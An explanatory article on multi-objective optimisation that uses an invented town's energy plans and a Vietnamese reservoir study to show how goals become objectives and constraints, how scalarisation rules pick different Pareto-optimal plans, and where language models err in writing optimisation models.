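# How AI optimises conflicting goals under constraints, and what its recommendations leave out

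## Goals, limits and trade-offs in an optimisation problem

Multi-objective optimisation is a branch of applied mathematics and computing that deals with decisions in which people have conflicting goals and money, law or physics limits what they can do. Finland's state-owned forests are a typical case. They supply timber, shelter wildlife and give people somewhere to walk, and these uses often conflict (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying key components for multiobjective forest management decisions*). People first describe the problem as a set of formulas. Software then searches the possible plans, usually far more than anyone could inspect, and returns the ones that offer the best compromises. It compares plans only by the quantities in the formulas, so the results depend heavily on what those formulas contain.

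The central idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and engineer who introduced it to compare options on more than one objective. Most of the notation comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics.

### The parts of a problem

Decision variables are the things planners can set, such as how many megawatts of solar panels to buy or whether to keep an old gas plant. Some variables can take any value in a range, and others only whole numbers. A yes-or-no choice becomes a variable that equals 0 or 1. A plan, which mathematicians write as $x$, gives a value to every variable. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices give about a million possible plans, and thirty give about a billion.

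An objective is a quantity that the planners want as small or as large as possible, such as total cost. Formally, it is a function $f$ that assigns a number to each plan. Textbooks tend to minimise every objective, which they can do because maximising $f$ is the same as minimising $-f$.

A constraint is a limit that a plan must meet to be allowed at all. By convention it takes the form of a function $g$ that may not exceed zero, so a budget of 14 million becomes "cost minus 14 is at most 0". (Some constraints are equations instead. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, their lecture notes from Leiden University, give conservation of mass in a chemical reactor as an example.) A plan that meets every constraint is feasible, and all such plans together make up the feasible set. With $m$ objectives and $k$ constraints, the whole problem reads:

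$$\text{minimise } f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(x) \le 0, \quad j = 1, \dots, k$$

The same quantity, such as cost, can appear both as an objective and in a constraint. A constraint is a pass-or-fail test. Under a budget of 14 million, plans that cost 6 million and 13.9 million both pass, while a plan that costs 14.1 million fails however good it is otherwise. If cost is also an objective, each million saved within the budget is an improvement.

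### Five plans for an invented town

In an invented example, a town has to replace its energy supply. Its council wants low cost and low emissions, and can spend up to 14 million. Engineers have drawn up five plans.

| Plan | Cost (millions) | Emissions (kilotonnes a year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | on the front |
| B | 10 | 7 | on the front |
| C | 12 | 3 | on the front |
| D | 15 | 2 | over budget |
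| E | 11 | 8 | worse than B on both counts |

Here the decision variable $x$ has five possible values, plans A to E. The first objective $f_1$ is cost, the second $f_2$ is emissions, and the single constraint is $g(x) = f_1(x) - 14 \le 0$. Plan D has the lowest emissions of the five, but it is infeasible because $g(D) = 15 - 14 = 1$, which is above zero.

Plan E fits the budget but is ruled out because plan B dominates it. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, $a$ dominates $b$ when $f_i(a) \le f_i(b)$ for every $i$ and $f_i(a) < f_i(b)$ for some $i$. B costs 10 million against E's 11 million and emits 7 kilotonnes against E's 8. B would still dominate E if they tied on one objective, as long as B stayed ahead on the other. Some methods don't guarantee that a plan is undominated, only that it is weakly Pareto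 optimal, meaning that no other feasible plan is strictly better on every objective at once. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) defines both properties. A plan that matched B's cost and emitted slightly more would be weakly Pareto optimal, although nobody who cared about emissions would choose it over B.

None of the plans A, B and C dominates another. A costs 4 million less than B but emits 3 kilotonnes more. C costs 2 million more than B but emits 4 kilotonnes less. A costs 6 million less than C but emits 7 kilotonnes more. Since no other feasible plan dominates any of them either, all three are Pareto optimal, and their objective values (6, 10), (10, 7) and (12, 3) form the Pareto front. The front consists of objective values, while *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) reserves the name "Pareto optimal set" for the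 plans. The distinction matters because two quite different plans can have the same cost and emissions, and so share a single point on the front.

Whether a plan is on the front depends on which objectives and constraints the model contains. Emmerich and Deutz show this with four cars and two objectives, low price and high top speed. A BMW dominates a Lincoln limousine because it is cheaper and faster. If the buyer also wants a long car, the Lincoln joins the front because, at eight metres, it is the longest. If the buyer instead refuses silver cars, the silver BMW leaves the feasible set, and the Lincoln joins the front because no other car dominated it. Exact ties aside, an extra objective never removes a plan from the front and may add new ones, whereas an extra constraint can enlarge the front, shrink it or leave it unchanged. In the town, plan E is in the Lincoln's position, since only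 B keeps it off the front.

Real problems usually have too many possible plans to list in a table. When variables can take any value in a range, there may be infinitely many Pareto optimal plans. *Efficient search strategies for constrained multiobjective blackbox optimization* (2025) explains that algorithms therefore look for a representative sample that approximates the Pareto front.

### Why the front does not settle the choice

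Dominance is a partial order, which means it ranks some pairs of plans but not others. It ranks B above E but doesn't rank A against C. To rank those two, someone has to decide whether cutting emissions by 7 kilotonnes a year is worth 6 million. A council that would pay a million per kilotonne should prefer C, and one that would pay only half a million should prefer A. Both councils can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about how much the emissions cut is worth, and the model contains no information about that.

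More computing power would not settle the choice between A and C either, because they would still be incomparable even if engineers worked out each plan's cost to the last penny. A plan on the front also need not be balanced. A is there because nothing cheaper exists, and it would stay there if its emissions were ten times as high. Choosing B because it is in the middle is itself a preference, and it has an odd consequence, since the council would spend 4 million to cut the first 3 kilotonnes and then decline to spend 2 million to cut the next 4. A rule that combines the two objectives into one score will always produce a winner or a tie, but somebody has to choose the rule.

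### Who acts at each stage

So the work falls into three stages: people write the model, software searches it, and people choose from what the search returns.

Modelling needs at least two parties. The decision maker is the person or body that chooses among the plans and is responsible for the choice. The analyst is a specialist in decision models who, according to *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026), builds the model with the decision maker and then formulates a recommendation. In the town, the decision maker is the council, which decides that cost and emissions count and sets the budget, while the analyst and the engineers supply the formulas. Afsar, Silvennoinen and Miettinen (2023), in *A Systematic Way of Structuring Real-World Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, observe that most studies assume the problem has been formulated correctly and only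 address how to solve it. They propose asking experts for the variables and constraints as well as the objectives, and checking the resulting model before anyone uses it to make a decision, because solving a wrong model wastes effort and gives meaningless results.

During the search the software does nearly all the work. An analyst picks the algorithm and decides when to stop it.

The decision maker must then choose a plan, which can be laborious. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of tools for this stage, estimates that a problem with five objectives can leave hundreds of plans to choose from. In a town, many people also have a say in the choice. *EquiCity Game* (2023), which describes a game for planning neighbourhoods together, cites an older warning that moving from one decision maker to several adds a great deal of complexity, because the task is no longer to find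 the plan that suits one person's preferences. Emmerich and Deutz also describe decision makers who return to the modelling stage to tighten the limits after seeing the trade-offs.

Sometimes nobody acts at the third stage. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat a recommendation as a potential decision that humans will evaluate, and as a decision if a system applies it automatically. In that case, whoever set up the system fixed the trade-off between money and emissions in advance, perhaps without noticing.

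### Which systems count as AI

Lawyers have found it hard to say whether optimisation software is AI. The same non-binding guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but exclude systems that merely speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. They also exclude classical heuristics, which are rule-of-thumb procedures that do not learn from data. A broad definition covering four kinds of software is more useful here, because a recommendation from any of them can leave out something people care about.

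Solvers are programs, such as Gurobi and CPLEX, that apply exact methods to the formulas. An exact method can guarantee that no feasible plan scores better than the one it returns on the chosen objective, but the computing time often becomes prohibitive as the problem grows. Evolutionary search does not offer that guarantee, but it can handle a wider range of problems. It combines and alters a population of candidate plans, keeps the better ones and repeats the cycle many times.

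Learned models are trained on data. One common type, a surrogate, predicts the value of an objective that would otherwise require a slow simulation. In Pareto set learning, which *GaussianPSL* (2025) develops further, a neural network learns to produce Pareto optimal plans directly, one for each weighting of the objectives a user might request.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take part in all three stages, with uneven results. In modelling, they turn a description in words into variables, objectives and constraints. One reason this is hard is that such descriptions often leave constraints implicit and rely on human experts to infer them, as *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) notes. For example, a request for the cheapest power supply rarely mentions that the lights must stay on at night. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*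 (2026) trains language models for the task by running what they write through a solver and using the outcome as feedback. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gathered results on eight modelling benchmarks. The best specialised model reached the right objective value at the first attempt on 74% of problems on average, and DeepSeek-R1, a general model from early 2025, on about 64%. The survey cautions that even a right value does not prove that the optimisation model behind it has the right structure.

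Zhang and colleagues tested three language models against classical methods on standard numerical test problems, and the language models did worse when they ran the search themselves. GPT-5-mini scored 0.90 on a measure of improvement with two variables but only 0.52 with ten, while two of the classical methods stayed above 0.98. None of the three language models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since. The models did better when they only adjusted the step size of an evolutionary search. All three then beat both a fixed step size and controllers trained for the task.

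A language model can sit between the decision maker and the optimiser at the choice stage, as in *ParetoChat* (2026). *ParetoChat* also describes a language-model agent that imitates the human side of the conversation. The agent asks for solutions, scores each one by calling a preference function as a tool, and looks for the highest score. A town council has no such function, so its task is harder than the agent's.

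### Goals and objectives

A goal is anything that the people concerned care about, whether or not the model contains it. An objective is a goal written into the model as a quantity to minimise or maximise. In the town, low cost and low emissions are goals that became objectives, and living within the town's means is a goal that became a constraint. The residents may well care about other things too, and any that no objective or constraint represents are omitted goals.

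"Goal" and "objective" are synonyms in everyday speech and often in technical writing. The European Commission, for example, defines explicit objectives as "clearly stated goals that are directly encoded by the developer into the system". But it distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to the system, from its intended purpose, which is external. An office assistant program may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help a department get its work done. Accurate answers contribute to that purpose but do not guarantee it.

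The same gap affects how the council should read its table. The four numbers prove that B dominates E on the two objectives, cost and emissions. A conclusion about goals, such as that nobody in the town has a reason to prefer E, follows only if cost and emissions are all that anyone there cares about.

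## How goals and limits are written into a model

Before a goal can enter a model, someone has to mention it, someone has to find a way to measure it, and an analyst has to turn the measure into a formula the software can handle. Suppose a resident complains that the hum of the power plant keeps her awake. The engineers could measure the hum in decibels outside the nearest bedrooms at night. The analyst then needs a single number for each plan, and could use either the average over all the houses or the level at the house where the hum is loudest. The choice matters because the average hardly changes when the hum gets much louder at one house out of hundreds.

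The goal can be lost at any of these steps. The resident may not think of the noise when the council asks what matters to her, or she may mention the look of the old riverside, which nobody knows how to measure. The engineers may use distance from the plant as a proxy for noise because they can read it off a map, although a quiet plant nearby can be less of a nuisance than a loud one further away. Or the analyst may leave noise out because the solver cannot handle its formula.

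### Goals that people forget to mention

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list their own goals for a decision they know well. In the first of three studies, they asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school, as all had recently done, and to write down everything relevant to the choice. The students then saw a list of 28 possible goals, which the researchers had compiled by brainstorming and talking to earlier students. Each student ticked the goals that mattered to them, noted which of these matched what they had already written, and ranked their top ten.

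Of 84 students, 62 filled in the forms correctly. On average, they had listed 7.4 goals but ticked 13.6 on the master list, including 7.6 that matched nothing they had written. Of the students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five goals, and 10% had missed the goal they ranked first.

Students in that study ranked the goals straight after the matching, so they might have favoured their own ideas to look competent. In study 2, executive MBA students therefore circled their top ten goals and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The result was worse, as 79% had missed at least one of their top five goals and 35% had missed their most important one.

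Study 3 involved students who were still choosing a summer internship. Benjamin Franklin observed in 1772 that hard choices are hard partly because the reasons for and against are never all in mind at once, and the researchers tested whether coming back to the question would help. They gave the students a week to think, sent a reminder and encouraged them to consult other people. When listing their goals, the students still missed more than half of the ones they later ticked. They rated the importance of the missed goals at 6.8 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for the goals they had listed.

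| Study | Decision | Usable responses | Goals ticked | Matched to own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | business school | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Keeney found a similar pattern at Seagate, a disc drive maker that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to merge them into one company with common aims. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific goals. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted. This was a looser test than the students faced, because nobody had to confirm each goal individually.

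The students may have missed goals because they didn't try very hard. Bond and colleagues reasoned that if so, the students with the shortest lists should have recognised the most missed goals afterwards. The correlation was instead slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against low effort, because a person with many goals will tend to both write more and tick more, which could hide the effect of laziness. The researchers also pointed out that almost everyone had written down some goals from outside their top ten, so they had not stopped at the obvious ones. The week of thinking time in study 3 and the Seagate interviews are stronger evidence, since those people had both time and a reason to care.

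The master list itself may have prompted agreement, which is harder to rule out. A student who reads "is enjoyable to do" on a printed list of internship goals is unlikely to deny that it matters. The researchers replied that the students were anonymous and were unlikely to give high ratings to goals they had ticked only to look thorough. In study 3 they also asked students to rate a goal that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9 out of 9. But that goal wasn't on the master list, so the researchers didn't test whether students would have ticked it. Including a few bogus goals on the list would have been a better check.

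Prompting may well have inflated the count of missed goals, but some evidence points the other way. Students left about half of each master list unticked. They were also generous in crediting themselves with matches. One claimed that wanting "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" was the same as wanting to meet senior managers. So the true number of missed goals could be lower or higher than the table shows. Prompting is a weaker explanation for why a third of the students in study 2 put a missed goal first. The researchers concede that they have no direct evidence that forgetting goals leads to worse decisions.

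### Prompts that lengthen the list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people forget their goals. They asked students to list their goals for buying a poster, showed them a longer list and asked why they had missed so many. In 78 usable answers, students blamed thinking too little 36% of the time and thinking too narrowly 49% of the time. By the students' own account, then, the objection about effort was partly right.

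In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 goals for choosing an internship and then received one of six prompts. Students who were simply asked to review their list added only 0.55 goals on average, and four in five added nothing. Others read that people usually miss more than half of their significant goals at the first attempt, and that the missed goals matter just as much. These students added 2.77 goals. When the same warning came with a request for at least three, six or nine more goals, students added 3.08, 3.90 and 4.87. They rated the added goals about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so the higher targets do not seem to have made them pad their lists.

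Examples did not help students list their goals in another experiment. Those who started from four sample goals missed 10.8 of the goals they later ticked, while those who started from a blank page missed 7.9. Bond and colleagues connect this to memory research, which has found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Students given category headings such as "personal costs" wrote longer lists but still missed 7.9 goals. A council that opens its consultation with "for example, cost and emissions" may therefore hear less about other goals.

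For groups, the researchers recommend that each person first makes a list alone and tries to double it, because discussion draws people towards ideas they hear from others. The group should merge the lists only after that. A public agency should also send the merged list back to each group it consulted and show how it dealt with that group's goals.

### Asking a chatbot for goals

A language model can produce a master list of goals for almost any decision in seconds. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared such lists with goals that decision analysts had published for six organisational or policy decisions, including evacuating large buildings and planning cybersecurity. They used a one-sentence request and a longer one that explained what makes a good set of goals. They then scored each list from 1 to 7 on nine properties and asked analysts who had written the original papers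 to review the scores.

The chatbot's goals were mostly sensible individually, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. As sets, they scored badly, with a median of 2.75 for completeness and, because most lists had 20 items, 2 for conciseness. The lists for building evacuation left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives, and those for self-driving vehicles left out speed and comfort. Keeney, who wrote the original evacuation study, judged that "both lists are better than most individuals could create", but that neither was fit for a proper decision analysis.

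One reason was that the chatbot kept listing means alongside ends, despite an instruction not to in the longer request. In the town, more solar panels are a means to lower emissions. If the analyst made the number of panels a third objective, plan E would only need more panels than B to join the Pareto front, even though it costs more and emits more than B. For most purposes, adding that objective would be a mistake, and the council would have to consider a useless plan.

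Better prompts reduced overlap among the goals more reliably than they made the lists complete. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert gave the chatbot techniques for thinking of goals and then had it revise its list after an expert critique. Both lists shrank to six goals with much less overlap. The completeness score rose from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity but fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug development. The chatbot's first list was close to complete for only one decision, energy planning in the US Department of Defense. The published goals for that decision came from public documents that may have been in the model's training data, whereas few towns have a comparable record of what their residents care about.

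These results come from an old and small model, and newer models may leave out less. Every list scored in the main comparison came from GPT-4o Mini. INFORMS's press release about the study, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 as the tools compared, but the researchers used these to check that the main findings held. Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič were more positive about ChatGPT and DeepSeek in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Supporting Multi-Criteria Decision Modelling Method DEX*. They found both helpful for collecting and structuring decision criteria, though not yet able to support the whole process.

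Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm before they look at the chatbot's list, so that the list does not anchor them. An analyst then merges the two lists, improves the merged list with the chatbot's help and removes overlaps, and the group checks the final set. The experiment with sample goals supports that order.

Even after a perfect brainstorm, two of the nine properties can conflict, namely that the set of goals should be complete and that each goal should be measurable. A complete set would include the look of the riverside, but that goal is probably not measurable. The analyst can either drop it and leave the set incomplete, or keep it and have someone invent a measure, such as the number of buildings from which people can see the plant. That measure is a proxy that covers only part of what the resident meant, and having software optimise it creates a separate problem.

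### Objective or constraint

Once a goal has a measure, the analyst can write it as an objective or as a constraint, and the choice can change the recommendation. Suppose the town's council keeps cost as its only objective and limits emissions to 7 kilotonnes a year. Plans B and C meet both this limit and the budget, and the software returns B because it is cheaper. Plan C would cut emissions by another 4 kilotonnes for 2 million, but reductions beyond the limit don't affect the model's choice.

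Now suppose the council sets the limit at 6.9 kilotonnes. Plan B exceeds it by 0.1, so the software returns C and the town pays 2 million more. No saving could make up for that excess. The budget is also a fixed limit, so plan D would be infeasible even if it emitted nothing. If the council had treated cost only as an objective, D would be on the front as the cleanest of the five plans.

A pass-or-fail test suits a legal or physical limit, such as the capacity of a cable, as long as the software enforces it exactly. It suits a preference less well, because the model treats a round number that somebody suggested in a meeting as strictly as a physical limit, and the council may not realise how much it is giving up to meet that number. Making the preference an objective avoids the sudden cut-off, but someone then has to weigh it against the other objectives, and the model can still accept a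 very bad value for it unless the analyst also sets a limit, as the town does with cost.

### Four formulations for one river

People can agree on the goals and still get different recommendations if they express those goals in different formulas. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) optimised the daily releases from the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The goals were to generate hydropower, supply water for farming and protect Hanoi from floods. Fuller reservoirs generate more power but have less room to catch a flood.

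The concern about floods was that the river would overtop Hanoi's dikes, which are 13.4 metres high. The measure was the water level at Hanoi. Actual damage was hard to estimate because dike breaches and new building keep changing the delta, so the team used a penalty curve that Vietnam's flood-control committee had suggested. The penalty is zero up to 6 metres, rises slowly to 11.25 metres, where a second alarm level lies, and climbs very steeply above that. This makes the penalty a proxy for damage. (Some proxies lose nothing. The team maximised electricity output instead of revenue, and because the government fixes the price, the two come to the same thing.)

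The agriculture ministry wanted cautious policies, so the first formulation looked at the worst case. The team simulated 50 different sequences of 20 years, averaged the daily penalty over each sequence, and minimised the highest of the 50 averages:

$$J_{\text{worst case}} = \max_{i=1,\dots,50} \; \frac{1}{7300} \sum_{t=1}^{7300} F(z_{t,i})$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is the water level at Hanoi on day $t$ of sequence $i$, $F$ is the penalty curve, and 7300 is the number of days in 20 years.

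The resulting policies were good at generating power but poor at preventing severe floods. Several did not protect Hanoi even against a 1-in-100-year flood, largely because of the averaging. On the penalty curve, five days at 8.1 metres count the same as two days at 11.25 metres, so frequent small floods can score the same as rarer large ones. A catastrophic flood is also averaged with many dry years. The policies kept the big reservoirs full for hydropower and relied on a small one to catch floods. When the big ones reached capacity, they had to spill.

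The second formulation used 1,000 simulated single years. For each year the team took the highest water level at Hanoi and subtracted 11.25 metres, counting lower levels as zero. They then minimised the value that only one year in a hundred exceeds:

$$J_{\text{flood}} = \text{99th percentile over } i \text{ of } \; \max_{t} \; \max(z_{t,i} - 11.25,\; 0), \qquad J_{\text{flood}} \le 2.15$$

In this formulation, flood level is both an objective and a constraint. Its limit of 2.15 metres is the gap between the alarm level and the top of the dikes. The team set no such limit in the first formulation because nobody could tell what penalty score would be acceptable. A constraint needs a number that someone can justify, which is easier in metres than in penalty points.

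This second formulation produced policies that held back the 100-year flood, including in a second set of simulations a hundred times larger. The policies also did well on the first formulation's flood penalty, although they had not been optimised for it, but they generated less hydropower. The second formulation had a separate objective for how long the water stays above 6 metres. This showed that operators have to accept moderately high water for longer to keep the peaks down, a conflict that the single penalty had hidden.

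The other two formulations kept the flood level formula but used averages for the remaining objectives. Their policies protected against floods less reliably on new simulated river flows than those from the second formulation. The fourth formulation also included an objective for steady hydropower from year to year, and its steadiest policies produced considerably less power on average.

The first formulation accounted for floods, with a curve supplied by the flood authority and a ministry asking for caution, but the mathematics still favoured hydropower. Quinn and colleagues discovered this only because they scored every policy on the formulas of all four versions. Choosing a compromise from the first version's Pareto front would not have avoided the problem, since the compromise they examined sometimes let the river overtop the dikes while some reservoirs still had room. Giuliani and Castelletti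 (2016) had concluded in *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies* that how well reservoir policies perform on new data depends at least as much on how analysts formulate the objectives as on how well the software optimises them.

The choice of solver restricts the formulas too. Linear programming requires every objective and constraint to be a weighted sum of the variables. Stochastic dynamic programming, a common method for reservoirs, requires analysts to split each objective into contributions from each time step, which rules out using an average for one goal and a worst case for another. An analyst using either method has to simplify or leave out any goal that doesn't fit. The team avoided these restrictions with evolutionary search, but the last three formulations took 1.7 million hours of computing time.

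### From a description to a model

A language model that turns a description into formulas also has to find the numbers and write code that a solver can run. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tests this on tasks where some of the numbers have to come from accompanying data. The language models write in AMPL, a language for optimisation problems that keeps the formulas in one file and the data in another. Some attempts fail because a formula uses an undeclared quantity, others because the data file gives values for something the formulas don't contain, and others because a semicolon is missing.

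Such errors are easy to notice because the program stops. A model that runs but is wrong is more dangerous, and this happens often. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation called ReLoop in which the solver could solve 91.1% of the models DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% were correct. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Newer versions of both have since come out. Both correctness rates are far below the 74% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the best specialised model, which only had to get the final objective value right. Results therefore depend heavily on which problems researchers pick and what they count as correct.

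According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, the most common mistakes in the formulas are missing or incorrect constraints, especially those that depend on knowledge experts take for granted. Variables of the wrong type are next, such as one that allows half a power station, followed by misread numbers and wrong objectives. The survey ranks these errors but doesn't give the share each accounts for. Asking a language model to reason step by step doesn't always help. It cut the accuracy of one specialised model, OptMATH-32B, from 56.2% to 30%, because the instructions conflicted with the format the model had learned in training.

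*OPT-Engine* (2026) tested the role of constraints more directly by changing one feature of a problem at a time. Accuracy held up when the wording became more complicated or when the objective changed but the structure didn't. It dropped substantially when the researchers added even simple constraints. They attribute the drop to language models relying on textbook versions of well-known problems and having seen few variants. If so, this is a serious weakness for planning, because local limits, such as a rule about noise at night, are the least likely to be in a textbook.

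A model can give the correct answer even when it is missing a constraint. For example, if the cheapest plan happens to meet a noise limit, a model without that limit will return the same plan, and the omission will matter only when prices change. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) therefore scores the variables, constraints and objective separately, using precision and recall. Suppose the correct model has ten constraints and a language model writes eight of them and nothing else. Its precision is 100% because all eight belong in the model, but the two omissions lower its recall to 80%.

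The benchmarks also contain errors. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, 11 experts checked the test problems by hand, with at least three reviewing each suspected error, and found high error rates. Some problems had illogical descriptions, some were unsolvable because their numbers were badly defined, and some had wrong reference answers. Most of the problems were also simple. The researchers removed the faulty ones and published a cleaned collection. Accuracy figures from the original benchmarks may be too high or too low. For example, a correct answer can be marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong.

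Even a clean benchmark tests only whether a language model reproduces what the description and the reference model contain. If the town's request mentions only cost, emissions and the budget, a language model that writes two objectives and one constraint receives a perfect score, even if the plant would disturb residents' sleep.

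## Combining several objectives into one score

Plans A, B and C are all on the town's Pareto front, so an analyst who wants a single recommendation needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns several objectives into one number or a single-objective problem. Four rules are common, and they do not all lead to the same plan for the town.

| Rule | Setting | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | weight on cost below 0.54 | C |
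| Weighted sum | weight on cost above 0.54 | A |
| Lowest cost with a cap (epsilon-constraint) | emissions at most 7 | B |
| Weighted Chebyshev distance | equal weights | B |
| Strict priority | cost first | A |
| Strict priority | emissions first | C |

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on cost, each plan's score is

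$$S(x) = w f_1(x) + (1-w) f_2(x)$$

and the lowest score wins. At equal weights A scores 8, B 8.5 and C 7.5, so the analyst recommends C.

As long as every weight is positive, the plan with the lowest score is Pareto optimal, because any plan that dominated it would score lower still. But some Pareto optimal plans never have the lowest score, whatever the weights, and B is one of them. Its score is $7 + 3w$, against $10 - 4w$ for A and $3 + 9w$ for C. B scores lower than A only if $w$ is below 3/7 (about 0.43), and lower than C only if $w$ is above 2/3 (about 0.67), so no weight meets both conditions. As $w$ rises, the recommendation switches from C to A at 7/13 (about 0.538), so an analyst who tries 0.53 and then 0.54 gets plans that differ by 6 million and 7 kilotonnes.

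No choice of weights selects B because the front has a dent there. On a chart with cost along the bottom and emissions up the side, a straight line from A to C passes through 5.3 kilotonnes at a cost of 10 million. B costs the same but emits 7, so it sits above the line. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum is like sliding a ruler in from the bottom left until it touches a plan. At any angle the weights allow, the ruler touches A or C before B. If B emitted only 5 kilotonnes, it would sit below the line from A to C, and weights between 0.50 and 0.56 would select it.

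A front that bulges towards the low corner is convex, and one that curves away from it is concave. Emmerich and Deutz explain that weights can reach every point of a convex front, except where the trade-off becomes infinitely steep, but only the ends of a concave one. Their example is fencing a rectangular field to enclose a large area with little fence. The Pareto optimal fields are squares of any size. With equal weights, the score is half the perimeter minus half the area, which is 0 for no field, 2 for a square with sides of 2 and −30 for one with sides of 10. Software that minimises this score will enlarge the field for as long as it can.

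Skipping B can be reasonable. A weighted sum implies a fixed price of $(1-w)/w$ million per kilotonne, and any fixed price that justifies moving from A to B also justifies the cheaper step from B to C. B makes sense if the price changes along the way, for example if the town can borrow 10 million cheaply but no more. Emmerich and Deutz describe a car buyer who gains little from extra speed above 180 km/h, and suggest converting each objective into a degree of satisfaction before weighting it.

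### Caps on all but one objective

The epsilon-constraint method keeps one objective and turns the others into constraints, each with a cap $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{minimise } f_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_2(x) \le \varepsilon_2, \; \dots, \; f_m(x) \le \varepsilon_m$$

The council that minimised cost with emissions capped at 7 kilotonnes used this method, and it got B. Any cap from 7 up to just below 10 also gives B. Caps of 10 or more give A, caps from 3 up to just below 7 give C, and a cap below 3 leaves no plan, because D exceeds the budget. The dent doesn't matter here, because the software takes the cheapest plan within the cap.

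Analysts can trace a whole front by repeating the run with different caps, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. Trying ten caps on one objective takes ten runs. With five objectives, four need caps, and trying every combination of ten levels for each takes 10,000 runs. To space the caps sensibly, the analyst also needs the best and worst value of each objective on the front, and Emmerich and Deutz warn that the worst values are hard to compute.

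The method can also handle ties badly, because it guarantees only a weakly Pareto optimal plan. If another plan matched B's cost but emitted only 6 kilotonnes, the software might still return B. A second run that minimises emissions among the cheapest plans solves this.

### Distance from the ideal point

The ideal point $z^*$ combines the best feasible value of each objective. In the town it is (6, 3), with A's cost and C's emissions, and no plan achieves both. The weighted Chebyshev rule measures how far each plan falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each gap by a weight, and judges the plan by its largest weighted gap:

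$$D(x) = \max_i \; w_i \, |f_i(x) - z_i^*|$$

The method chooses the option with the smallest $D$. With both weights set to 1, the distances are 7 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C and 5 for E, so it chooses B. Points at the same distance form a square around the ideal point, and the corner of a square can reach into a dent that a straight line would miss.

The score must use the largest gap. If the analyst added the gaps instead, A would score 7, B 8 and C 6, and C would win, as it does in the equally weighted sum. B is also the best plan by straight-line distance, but that method fails when the dent is deeper. Without B, plan E would be on the front and would be the best plan under the Chebyshev rule, but no weights would make it the best by straight-line distance.

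Emmerich and Deutz show that, with suitable weights, the Chebyshev rule can reach every point on any front. (They conclude that it is the only such rule, but their table correctly includes the epsilon-constraint method as well.) However, the rule considers only the largest gap. A plan costing 9 million and emitting 7 kilotonnes would dominate B, yet the two would tie at a distance of 4. The usual remedy is to add the sum of the objectives, multiplied by a small factor, to the distance. If the factor were above 1 in the town example, the sum would outweigh the distance and the rule would choose C.

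The ideal point can also move because of a plan that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposed such a plan, costing 2 million and emitting 30 kilotonnes. The best cost would fall to 2 million, the distances would become 7 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C, and the recommendation would switch from B to A.

### Strict priority order

Under a strict priority order, also known as a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words this way, the software minimises the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. With two objectives, $x$ beats $y$ if

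$$f_1(x) < f_1(y), \quad \text{or} \quad f_1(x) = f_1(y) \text{ and } f_2(x) < f_2(y)$$

If cost comes first, A wins, and if emissions come first, C wins. B is best at neither and never wins.

The winner is always Pareto optimal, and nobody has to set a price or a cap. But if engineers calculate costs to the last penny, plans hardly ever tie, so the lower-ranked objective has almost no effect on the choice. A plan one penny cheaper than A would win even if it emitted a hundred times as much. Analysts can soften the rule with a tolerance. If the council treats every plan within 4 million of the cheapest as a tie, A and B remain, and B wins on emissions.

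### What a weight means

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the objective, so weights of 0.9 on cost and 0.1 on emissions don't necessarily mean that cost matters nine times as much. In the town, these weights select A when emissions are measured in kilotonnes. If the engineers report emissions in tonnes instead, A's 10 becomes 10,000 and C's 3 becomes 3,000, and the same weights select C, the most expensive plan within the budget. The council's opinion has not changed, but the weights now put a price of 0.11 million on each tonne instead of each kilotonne. The weight on cost would have to exceed 0.999 to select A again.

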